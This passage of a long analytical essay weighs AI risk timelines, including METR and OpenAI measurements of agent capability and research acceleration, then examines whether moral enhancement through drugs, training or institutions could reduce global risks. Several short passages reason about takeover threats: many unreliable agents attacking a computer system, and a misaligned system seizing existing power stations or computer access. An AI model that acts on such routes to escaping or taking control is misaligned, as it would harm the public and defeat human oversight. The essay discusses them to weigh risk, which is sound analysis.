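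Equal doublings may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks every measure of AI capability has this problem. He points out that a degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no unit of capability always represents the same amount of improvement. If he is right, nobody can strictly say that general AI capability is growing exponentially, or that it has stopped doing so.

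*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came close to an acceptable standard. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to get moral advice from them soon.

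### Evidence from inside the companies

Step 1 becomes more urgent if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this has begun. Anthropic's scores on well-defined tasks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

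METR cautioned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated informally that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot judge the rest of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but readers still have to take METR's word for an important conclusion.

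A faster pace doesn't mean that present models are already catastrophic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI has published more detail about ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real tasks without help:

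| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue against the forecasters. He calculates that agents can complete real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the task length at that success rate grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts implied.

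He makes a strong case that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in an office. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement at lower success rates. In October the agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. The comparison is rough because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

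Unreliable systems can also be dangerous. An employer needs an agent to get nearly everything right, but an attack may need only one success among many attempts. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of finding a way into a computer system, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%. Reliability matters much more for the worst outcome, because a system would have to succeed at a long series of difficult steps to take lasting control from people who were trying to stop it. Naam's evidence therefore casts more doubt on an imminent takeover than on agents' ability to do serious damage.

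### Whether the argument needs an early date

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects the most alarming forecasts from November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning a period when AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will fall. Cotra says that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. The article notes that these dates are extreme even among people who worry about AI, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years away.

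Other researchers have given much later dates. Gloor cites a 2016 survey in which Müller and Bostrom asked leading AI researchers when they thought human-level AI, meaning machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, would be as likely as not to exist. The median answer was 2050 and the average was 2072. These answers predate modern chatbots, and human-level AI is a lower bar than extreme superintelligence. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding argues that AI might come to dominate the future only gradually, over many decades or even centuries.

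The forecasts of when the machines will arrive are too far apart for a funder to rely on any one of them, but the case for starting now also depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose that learning to train powerful systems safely would take 15 years of research. The probabilities below are invented.

| When powerful AI arrives | Chance | Ready if work starts now | Ready if work starts in 10 years |
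|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 years | 30% | No | No |
| In 15 to 25 years | 30% | Yes | No |
| Later or never | 40% | Yes | Yes |

In this example, starting now raises the chance of being ready from 40% to 70%, even though powerful AI is probably more than 15 years away. The entire gain comes from the middle row. If powerful AI were certain to arrive in 2027, a 15-year programme would finish too late even if it began now. A funder who believed Kokotajlo should prefer work that pays off within months, such as better isolation and monitoring of agents. A funder who expected a slower arrival could pay for basic research and for training new researchers.

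Early work can also go to waste. A researcher in 2005 could not have known that the leading systems of 2026 would learn largely from human writing. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once there is a finished system to study, and Vinding suggests saving money and building a movement so that people can act later with better information. This makes sense for research that depends on a particular design, but it is less convincing for laws and international agreements, which take years to negotiate and depend less on technical details. Waiting also works only if people recognise the right moment and still have time to use their savings.

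The next grant for work on AI risk may do less good than it would have a few years ago, because others are already responding to the problem. According to OpenAI, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, growing significantly faster after the Hugging Face incident. A funder might therefore do more good by supporting work that the companies have little reason to do, such as independent investigations of their failures.

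### Whether superintelligence is a clear idea

Vinding thinks much of the discussion confuses two meanings of intelligence. One is cognitive ability, roughly what goes on inside a single head or computer. The other is the ability to achieve goals in general, which also depends on tools, energy and the rest of the economy. He says that if everyone woke up with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even a brilliant engineer could not double their efficiency more than a couple of times. People who conclude that a cleverer machine could do anything overlook these limits.

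Vinding also rejects the popular comparison in which a superintelligence stands to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Humans have language and science, while chimpanzees have neither. He calls this a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. A machine could improve on human physics, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some.

In his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding also doubts that machines designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. He quotes Naam's example of Intel, which has long used its own chips to design faster ones. Intel benefited from this feedback loop, but its growth slowed as it got bigger. Vinding expects that if software suddenly became easy to improve, shortages of hardware and energy would hold progress back. The evidence on this is thin. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the coming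 year but, according to Infobae, had little confidence in this conclusion.

These are good objections to the picture of an almost omnipotent machine, but the four-step argument does not depend on that picture. A system with the wrong aims would not need to build better power stations if it could gain control of existing ones. A human fraudster succeeds in much the same way, by getting a bank to move money it already holds. The system also would not have to be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Being faster and more numerous than its human opponents might be enough, particularly if companies and governments had already given it access to their computers.

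Vinding's doubts have a greater effect on what people should work on. If power spreads among thousands of AI systems that develop gradually, making one of them safe will not be enough. Laws, institutions and shared values might matter more than the design of any single machine, because they influence many systems at once. Vinding includes wisdom and general values among the things altruists could improve for this purpose. On that view, some kinds of moral enhancement would be a way of reducing AI risk.

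### What success would leave undone

Suppose researchers solved intent alignment, so that every AI system tried to do what its operators wanted. A debt charity's AI helpline would then try to get callers out of debt. But a ruthless debt collector could buy the same system, and it would try just as hard to do what he wanted.

Political work on AI could prevent some of this by making certain uses illegal or limiting who can have the most powerful systems, but it could not make the people with access use them well. A government might lawfully use an obedient system to watch its critics, and voters who cared little about distant strangers could ask their own AI systems to find cheaper flights but never to help fight malaria. Nuclear weapons would also remain, and leaders could still order their use without help from any AI.

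Intent alignment alone could increase the danger from malicious people, because a perfectly obedient system would use expert knowledge of virology to help any user who asked, unless its developers had trained it to refuse some requests.

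## Are the main human failures moral or intellectual?

An AI system that did exactly what people asked would carry out their bad decisions as faithfully as their good ones, so it would still matter why people decide badly. Persson and Savulescu mainly blame weak altruism and a weak sense of justice, while Harris puts more of the blame on ignorance and poor reasoning. Both explanations may leave out a large part of the problem, because decent and well-informed people can do great damage together when each of them gains from it.

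### Four explanations for the same failure

Suppose four neighbours heat their houses with old oil boilers, although each could afford a cleaner heat pump. Anna doesn't care what her emissions do to strangers. Ben cares, but he thinks the climate isn't changing. Carla knows and cares about the harm, but she has been putting off ordering a heat pump for six years. Dev would gladly pay his share of a national programme to replace every boiler, since a stable climate is worth more to him than the heat pump would cost. But replacing only his own boiler would cost him thousands and make no noticeable difference to the climate.

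Counting boilers would not tell these people apart. They would respond differently to attempts to change their behaviour:

| Explanation | What should work | What should fail | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference (Anna) | Making her care about strangers | Facts about harm to strangers | Moral enhancement |
| Misunderstanding (Ben) | Accurate information that he can follow | Appeals to his conscience | Education, cognitive enhancement |
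| Weak self-control (Carla) | A deadline, or an installer who turns up unless she cancels | More arguments | Moral aids, treatments that strengthen the will |
| Bad incentives (Dev) | A rule that binds everyone | Appeals to act alone | Taxes, laws and treaties |

Rakić and Ćirković attribute much of the difficulty of limiting climate change to a lack of coordination, which is also Dev's problem. But the moral enhancement they recommend is supposed to give people a longer-term perspective and more respect for liberty, and Dev may already have plenty of both.

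But incentives cannot explain all climate inaction. Dev supports the national programme because he would benefit from it, but much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people not yet born. If a programme cost everyone now alive more than it saved them, selfish voters would reject it even if it bound everybody equally. Only concern for later generations could change the result, and to that extent the failure is moral.

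### Whether better reasoning is the best moral enhancement

At a 2013 public debate in Belgrade, Harris confirmed his view that the most reliable way to improve people morally is to improve their intellectual powers. *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015) contains the transcript.

Harris's main example is prejudice. The philosopher Thomas Douglas had suggested weakening two emotions that get in the way of morality, an aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse toward violent aggression. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris replies that racial aversion probably differs from an aversion to spiders because it usually rests on beliefs, such as the belief that members of a group are dangerous, and on careless generalisation from a few cases. People can discover that such beliefs are false.

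Douglas replies in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that an emotion can depend on beliefs and still respond to direct treatment. This seems right. A man may fear flying because he overestimates how often planes crash. A sedative will calm him, but he will still have the false belief when it wears off.

Harris's argument about distance is better. He worries that a drug that increased sympathy would make people rush to help someone who fell down in front of them, and make them less aware of people out of sight who needed help more. Caring about the whole planet requires imagination and the ability to generalise from the people one can see. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to fight climate change with empathy, because most of the victims are far away or not yet born.

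Some disasters also happen without any bad motive. Harris cites Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples of accident and negligence, and quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that "in a global village there will be global village idiots". Kindness would not help a reactor operator who misunderstood his instruments, but it might reduce negligence, since someone who cares more about the people living nearby has more reason to check twice.

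Rakić (2014), in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, objects that Harris gives too little attention to the gap between what people believe is right and what they do. A man could come to understand that racial prejudice is wrong without gaining any motivation to act on that understanding. Harris himself writes that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, a remark Persson and Savulescu quote in their reply. He explains that people have many purposes besides being good, and usually focus more on those. This describes Carla well, and it suggests that reading more about the climate will not get her to order her heat pump. Even Carter and Gordon, who think cognitive and moral enhancement are inseparable as aims, reject Plato's view that people who know what is right will do it.

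Weak self-control is hard to classify as either a moral or an intellectual failing. In the Belgrade debate, Savulescu called Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, partly a moral enhancer because it helps children control their impulses and do what they know is right. Harris valued it more as a cognitive enhancer because it helps the same children concentrate at school. They still agreed on giving the drug. A funder who concluded that weak self-control was the main human failing would not have to decide which kind it was.

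### Whether ethics professors behave better

If careful thought about ethics made people behave much better, professional ethicists should behave much better too. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared ethicists, mostly with other philosophers, on 18 measures of conduct. Several did not depend on professors' self-reports. The researchers sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, checked public voting records, and counted the cups that audiences left behind at philosophy conferences.

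Ethicists answered 62% of the emails and other philosophers 59%, a gap that could easily be due to chance even with more than 3,000 emails sent. At ethics sessions 17% of the audience left a cup behind, compared with 18% at other sessions. Among copies that were off the shelf at university libraries, 8.5% of obscure ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, although nobody knows who took them.

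Schwitzgebel and Rust then combined 17 of the measures. Ethicists fell short of the standard in 20.8% of about 8,500 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of about 9,600. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. Ethicists could still be better or worse in particular ways, but a large average difference on these measures is unlikely.

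Ethicists hold stricter moral opinions than professors outside philosophy. They were 41 percentage points more likely to rate regular meat eating as bad, but only 8 points less likely to say they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal. The survey also measured how closely professors' opinions matched their conduct, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The overall figures were low in all three groups, at 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors in other fields. Ethicists' conduct matched their opinions unusually well on voting and unusually badly on charitable donations.

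*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presents these results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has great power over moral life. Later surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and China found broadly the same pattern, although German-speaking ethicists did report eating less meat than their colleagues. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* offers some evidence that teaching can also change conduct on this one subject.

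These studies weaken the case that more ethical theory will make people good. They are weaker evidence against Harris's view, which recommends general education and sharper thinking. The studies compared only professors, all of them highly educated, so the results cannot show whether education had made them all better than they would otherwise have been. They also measured small acts, such as answering emails and clearing away cups, which are very different from resisting a dictator or preventing a war.

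### A trap that catches decent people

Dev's problem is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Suppose two countries each decide whether to cut their emissions. The numbers below are the points one country earns.

| | The other country cuts | The other country pollutes |
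|---|---|---|
| This country cuts | 3 | 0 |
| This country pollutes | 5 | 1 |

Polluting earns a country 5 points instead of 3 if the other country cuts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other pollutes. Two selfish countries will therefore both pollute and earn 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by both cutting.

Now suppose that each country cares about the other, so that it adds a fraction *a* of the other's points to its own. If the other country cuts, cutting is worth 3 + 3*a* and polluting is worth 5, because the country that is left cutting alone earns nothing. Cutting is better if

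3 + 3*a* > 5, or *a* > 2/3.

If the other country pollutes, cutting is worth 5*a* and polluting is worth 1 + *a*, so cutting is better if *a* is above 1/4. Cutting becomes the best choice whatever the other country does only when *a* reaches 2/3. (At exactly 2/3, the two choices tie if the other country cuts.)

A penalty can have the same effect without any moral change. If a country loses *f* points whenever it pollutes, a selfish country will cut in response to cutting if 3 > 5 − *f*, and in response to polluting if 0 > 1 − *f*. Any penalty above 2 points satisfies both conditions. If the countries also care about each other, the penalty only has to exceed 2 − 3*a*:

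| Weight on the other country's points (*a*) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0 |

Morals and institutions are therefore substitutes in this model. Every extra tenth of concern for the other country reduces the necessary penalty by 0.3 points. But concern would have to be very strong to secure cooperation alone. At *a* = 0.5, a citizen would value a dollar for a foreign stranger as much as 50 cents for herself, which is far more generous than most people are. Two countries full of such citizens would still need a small penalty to cooperate reliably, because without one each would prefer to pollute while the other cut back.

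Moral improvement on one side can also reward the other for staying selfish. If one country has a weight of 0.7 and the other has none, the caring country cuts pollution and earns nothing, while the selfish one pollutes and earns 5. Their total is higher than if both had polluted, but the selfish country gets all of the gain. Any voluntary programme of moral enhancement faces this problem, regardless of who volunteers.

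Even selfish countries would want a penalty that applied to both, because each would then earn 3 points instead of 1. A national government can tax its own polluters, but there is no world government to penalize countries. Countries can punish one another to some extent, for example by charging a tariff on goods from those that do not tax carbon.

A moral change could also work like a penalty. Suppose a president has promised to cut emissions, and the shame of breaking her word would lower her payoff by more than 2 points. She will keep the promise even if she gives no weight to foreigners' welfare. It may be easier to teach people to keep agreements than to make them care two-thirds as much about strangers as about themselves. Penalties also depend on honesty, because a carbon tax achieves little if the inspectors take bribes. Some moral improvement would therefore make institutions work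 better, even though the two are only substitutes in the simple calculation.

### Whether intelligence helps people cooperate

People have more reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they play it repeatedly with the same partner, because a player who cheats in one round can lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested whether more intelligent people are better at taking this into account. They measured people's intelligence and personality and put those with similar scores into the same group. Two days later, pairs from the same group played repeated games that ended at a random time.

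In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players earned 48 each and two who defected earned 25 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and left the other with 12. Cheating a cooperative partner therefore gained only 2 units immediately but could cost 23 in every later round. Let *p* be the chance that the game continues after each round, which makes the expected number of further rounds *p*/(1 − *p*). If the partner would never cooperate again after being cheated, cooperation pays when

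23 × *p*/(1 − *p*) > 2,

which is true whenever *p* is above 8%.

Cooperation started at similar levels, then rose until it was almost complete in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. The personality traits conscientiousness and agreeableness had only a temporary effect. Agreeableness includes altruism and trust and is the trait closest to kindness, so it is encouraging for Harris that intelligence did more for cooperation in the long run.

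Proto and colleagues' explanation is less favourable to him. They thought a typical student could easily see that cooperation was the best long-term arrangement. They expected intelligence to matter most when players had to resist an immediate gain, and it did. They compare the failures to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule correctly but does not apply it when needed. The more intelligent players may therefore have done better because they were more attentive and consistent, which would make them better versions of Carla rather than of Ben.

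The players did not need to care about each other either. Burglars who hope to work together again have good reason to keep their promises to one another. This kind of prudence protects people who can retaliate. Future generations cannot, so a population of very intelligent egoists might make excellent trade agreements and still leave its descendants a ruined climate.

Cooperation also depends on who is in the group. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos report more cooperation in mixed groups than in groups sorted by IQ in *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*. But in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players each other's intelligence scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher-scoring players put less trust in lower-scoring partners. A society in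 which only some people had visibly enhanced their intelligence could have the same problem.

### Reasoning, security and the decline of violence

Pinker thinks that better reasoning has helped make societies less violent. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he points out that scores on intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century, most steeply on questions that call for abstract thought. He argues that people who are used to abstract thought find it easier to see that their interests are not special, and to treat war as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win. He also credits the state, describing the temptation to attack as a two-player dilemma in which the state keeps the peace by punishing the aggressor.

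The timing does not fit the argument very well. American soldiers scored much higher in the Second World War than in the First, and Germany was one of the best-educated countries in the world when Hitler came to power. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study rare and extreme events, also dispute that the long peace between the great powers shows that the danger has declined. If world wars occur at random, once a century on average, the chance of going 80 years without one is e^(−0.8), or about 45%, so such a peace would be unremarkable even if nothing had improved. This criticism is weaker against Pinker's figures for murder, which happens often enough to reveal a trend.

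The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give more weight to the conditions in which people live. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they accept that present morality is poorly suited to nuclear weapons and climate change, but argue that culture can change it far more than supporters of moral bioenhancement suppose. On their account, people are more willing to extend concern beyond their own group when they are safe from violence, scarcity and infectious disease. One of their main examples of this wider concern is the abolition of slavery. They expect ordinary moral progress to achieve more than drugs or genetic changes.

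If Buchanan and Powell are right, Anna's indifference to strangers might be a moral failing that she would partly overcome if she were less worried about losing her job. So even proof that people care too little would not show that a foundation should fund moral bioenhancement, since peacekeeping or public health might do more to make people care.

But security may not be enough. Some of the safest and richest countries have very high emissions per person. Abolition was also slow, and in the United States it took a civil war, which is a discouraging precedent for problems that require most of the world to cooperate within a few decades.

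### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

The race to build more capable AI is a useful test of the four explanations, because many of the people involved say they are worried about it. A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to its rivals, but if all the companies race, they share the risk of a disaster. Unlike much of the harm from climate change, such a disaster could strike the people making the decisions, so they have a self-interested reason to want an agreement.

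In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Bad incentives would explain this, since the company remained willing to stop only when stopping would put it at little disadvantage. It also looks like a failure of self-control, because the company had made a pledge it could revoke and revoked it when the restriction became burdensome. But an indifferent company that had never meant to pause might have done the same, so the change of policy cannot settle the question by itself.

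A better test is whether a company would accept limits that also bound its rivals. In July, a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" urged a slower pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

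Amodei's position resembles Dev's: he will take a small step alone but wants others to join him before he makes a large sacrifice. That fits the explanation from incentives fairly well. The evidence is still weak, because signing a letter or praising an agreement requires almost no sacrifice until there is an agreement to obey. A slowdown might also suit companies that are already ahead, by making it harder for others to catch up. The evidence would be more convincing if Anthropic supported a specific, enforceable limit that would cost it money.

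Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety and security reasons. If companies can be relied on to do this, there is no trap to escape, so he and Amodei may simply disagree about the facts. If Zuckerberg is wrong, his mistake is intellectual, though his business interests may make his view easier for him to believe. The delay is some evidence that Meta is not indifferent to the danger, but it doesn't show what Meta would do if waiting meant losing the market to a rival.

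Donald Trump's refusal matters more, because the American government can impose penalties on American companies that they cannot impose on one another. Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that he had rejected guardrails for AI, and later in September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He may think the danger is small, or he may fear that China would overtake a country that slowed down. In the second case, the two governments would be in the same position as the companies, but with no higher authority to impose penalties on them. An enforceable agreement that slowed both countries equally would help distinguish these explanations, because a president who worried about the danger but feared falling behind would have reason to sign it, and one who saw no danger would not.

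Making one chief executive more conscientious would do little in any of these cases unless her rivals became more conscientious too. If she stopped alone, another company could take her customers, or her own board could replace her. Funding ways to check whether companies and countries are keeping an agreement looks more useful, because a leader who wants to slow down still has a reason to race if she expects the others to cheat.

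## Can people be made morally better, and how quickly?

Moral enhancement could still be worth funding alongside better incentives if it worked. A funder would need to know whether a method changes what people do or only what they say is right, how long the change lasts, whether it is an improvement, and whether the method could reach many people within years. Researchers have tried drugs, brain stimulation, meditation, therapy, ethics classes and chatbots, but few of their experiments measure behavior for more than a few hours.

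### Citalopram and the price of hurting a stranger

In one of the best drug experiments, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*) gave 89 healthy volunteers a single dose of either a placebo or citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices and carried it out.

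The researchers fitted a formula to these choices. Leaving out a correction for people's special dislike of losses, it gives the value of a deal that brings *m* extra pounds and *s* extra shocks as

(1 − κ)*m* − κ*s*,

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person minds the shocks. She accepts the deal if it pays more than κ/(1 − κ) pounds per shock. If κ is 0.3, for example, her price is about 43p.

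On the placebo, people wanted about 44p for each shock to the stranger and 35p for each shock to themselves. Most people in these experiments were more reluctant to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram raised the two prices to 73p and 60p, and people who had taken it gave the stranger 35 fewer shocks on average. In a companion experiment with 86 volunteers, a dose of levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, had a weaker, opposite effect. People who took it were no more reluctant to shock the stranger than to shock themselves, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on the placebo did.

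So a pill can change how people treat a stranger when money is at stake. But citalopram increased people's reluctance to hurt themselves by as much as their reluctance to hurt a stranger, which suggests that it made them dislike pain more in general, rather than care more about others.

An earlier experiment with citalopram, *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), gives more reason to doubt that the drug changes people for the better. Volunteers considered dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Citalopram made them more likely to judge the killing unacceptable when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers, which spared the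 proposer a loss but also let the unfairness go unpunished. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice, but this drug may strengthen altruism at the expense of the sense of justice.

Its effects were also larger in people who already had a lot of empathy, which is the opposite of what anyone hoping to protect the world from callous people would want.

Harris and Sarah Chan have called the drug's effect a moral step backwards. They ask whether Jasper Schuringa would have jumped on the bomber on the flight to Detroit if he had been more averse to harming people. *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION* replies that the evidence concerned harm to innocent people in hypothetical dilemmas that often have no agreed answer, whereas almost everyone agrees that Schuringa did right. The other passengers did nothing because they were afraid. This is a fair reply, but the later experiment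 with shocks makes the worry a little more serious, because citalopram changed people's real choices and also made them more protective of themselves.

These experiments used single doses and tested people within hours, so they cannot show what months of treatment would do. Distributing the drugs would be easy by comparison, since about one in nine American adults already takes medication for depression. But it would be hard to learn from these patients whether long treatment makes people kinder, because depression also affects how people treat each other.

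### Oxytocin and favouritism

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, has been the most popular candidate for a moral drug. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more trusting with money. By 2015, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to repeat the result. The senior author of the original paper then joined a large replication whose plan the team registered in advance. In 2020 that team reported that it could no longer endorse the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust.

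Another well-known experiment measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves, and found that oxytocin spray had a very large effect. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) tried twice to reproduce this result and failed. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one. The spray seems to have only small effects on empathy, according to a pooled analysis of more than 1,100 people cited in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a review of treatments.

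The psychologist Carsten De Dreu studied whom oxytocin's effects benefit. In three of his team's experiments, summarised in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods*, people who took oxytocin trusted and favoured members of their own group more, but were no more hostile to outsiders. In *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (2012), De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues then had men play a game for money against a rival group. They varied how badly the rivals could hurt the player himself and how badly they could hurt his teammates. Oxytocin made the men less willing to cooperate with the rivals when their teammates were vulnerable.

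In another experiment by Shalvi, 60 men predicted coin tosses and could lie about their success to earn money for their group. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* reports that the men who had taken oxytocin lied more and lied faster.

Later work qualifies this view but does not reverse it. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* concludes that oxytocin makes people like their own group more and leaves their feelings about outsiders unchanged. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when their groups were not competing. *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues,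 2024) links oxytocin's effect on group loyalty to how a person's testosterone responds.

Favouritism can do harm without any hatred of outsiders. If an official who buys school uniforms grew fonder of her brother-in-law while her feelings about everyone else stayed the same, she would be more tempted to give him the contract. The neglect that worries Persson and Savulescu also comes mostly from caring too little about people outside one's own circle, and a drug that increased concern only within that circle would not reduce it.

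### Other treatments for the brain

Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine reviewed four kinds of drug and three kinds of brain stimulation and concluded that moral enhancement with these methods is not feasible in the near future. NC State's *Study* (2017), an announcement from Dubljević's university, lists their objections. Amphetamines increase motivation for everything, including wrongdoing, and can be addictive. Beta blockers, used to treat high blood pressure, reduced unconscious racist responses but also dulled other emotions. SSRIs, such as citalopram, reduce aggression but can have serious side effects. Dubljević and Racine found no evidence that deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery, affects moral behaviour.

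Magnetic or electrical stimulation through the skull has made some people's answers to moral dilemmas more utilitarian. Dubljević doubts that this makes anyone more moral, and a philosopher who rejects utilitarianism would say it makes them worse.

*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* is more optimistic about a narrower aim. It predicts that stimulation could help people act on moral motives they already have, which is the help the ethics professor with the steak needs. But it warns that changing a single mental process can make people behave better in one situation and worse in another.

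Fish oil has a better record than most of these treatments. In 2024 Adrian Raine and Lia Brodrick pooled 29 randomised trials and found that omega-3 supplements reduced aggression modestly, at least in the short term. The supplements are cheap and already widely sold. They would be worth a foundation's money to reduce fights in prisons or schools, but a slightly less aggressive population would not obviously do more about climate change.

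### Training and therapy

The ReSource project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer in Germany, tested how far mental training can change people. Volunteers practised for nine months, in three courses of equal length. One course trained attention, one trained compassion, gratitude and the handling of difficult emotions, and one trained people to understand their own and others' thoughts. Participants met a teacher every week and practised at home on most days.

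Anne Böckler, Singer and colleagues reported in 2018 that altruistic behaviour, measured partly by what people gave away in games played for money, increased after the course on compassion. Training attention or the understanding of other minds did not have this effect. This change is easier to approve of than the effect of citalopram, because people gave more to others at their own expense. But participants had volunteered for nine months of meditation, so they were probably more willing to change than most people.

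The three-month compassion course would also be slow to spread. A teacher who taught ten groups of 20 people at a time, four times a year, would train 800 people a year. At that rate, 125,000 teachers would need a year to train 100 million people, fewer than one in fifty of the world's adults.

Some of the strongest evidence on conduct comes from Liberia, where the economist Christopher Blattman and colleagues worked with 999 men in Monrovia who were at high risk of crime and violence. They offered some of the men eight weeks of group therapy, which taught self-control and a new way of seeing themselves, and gave some $200. Ten years later, men offered both still reported about half as much crime and violence as men offered neither. Therapy alone had a much smaller lasting effect. The money probably gave the men time to practise their new way of life.

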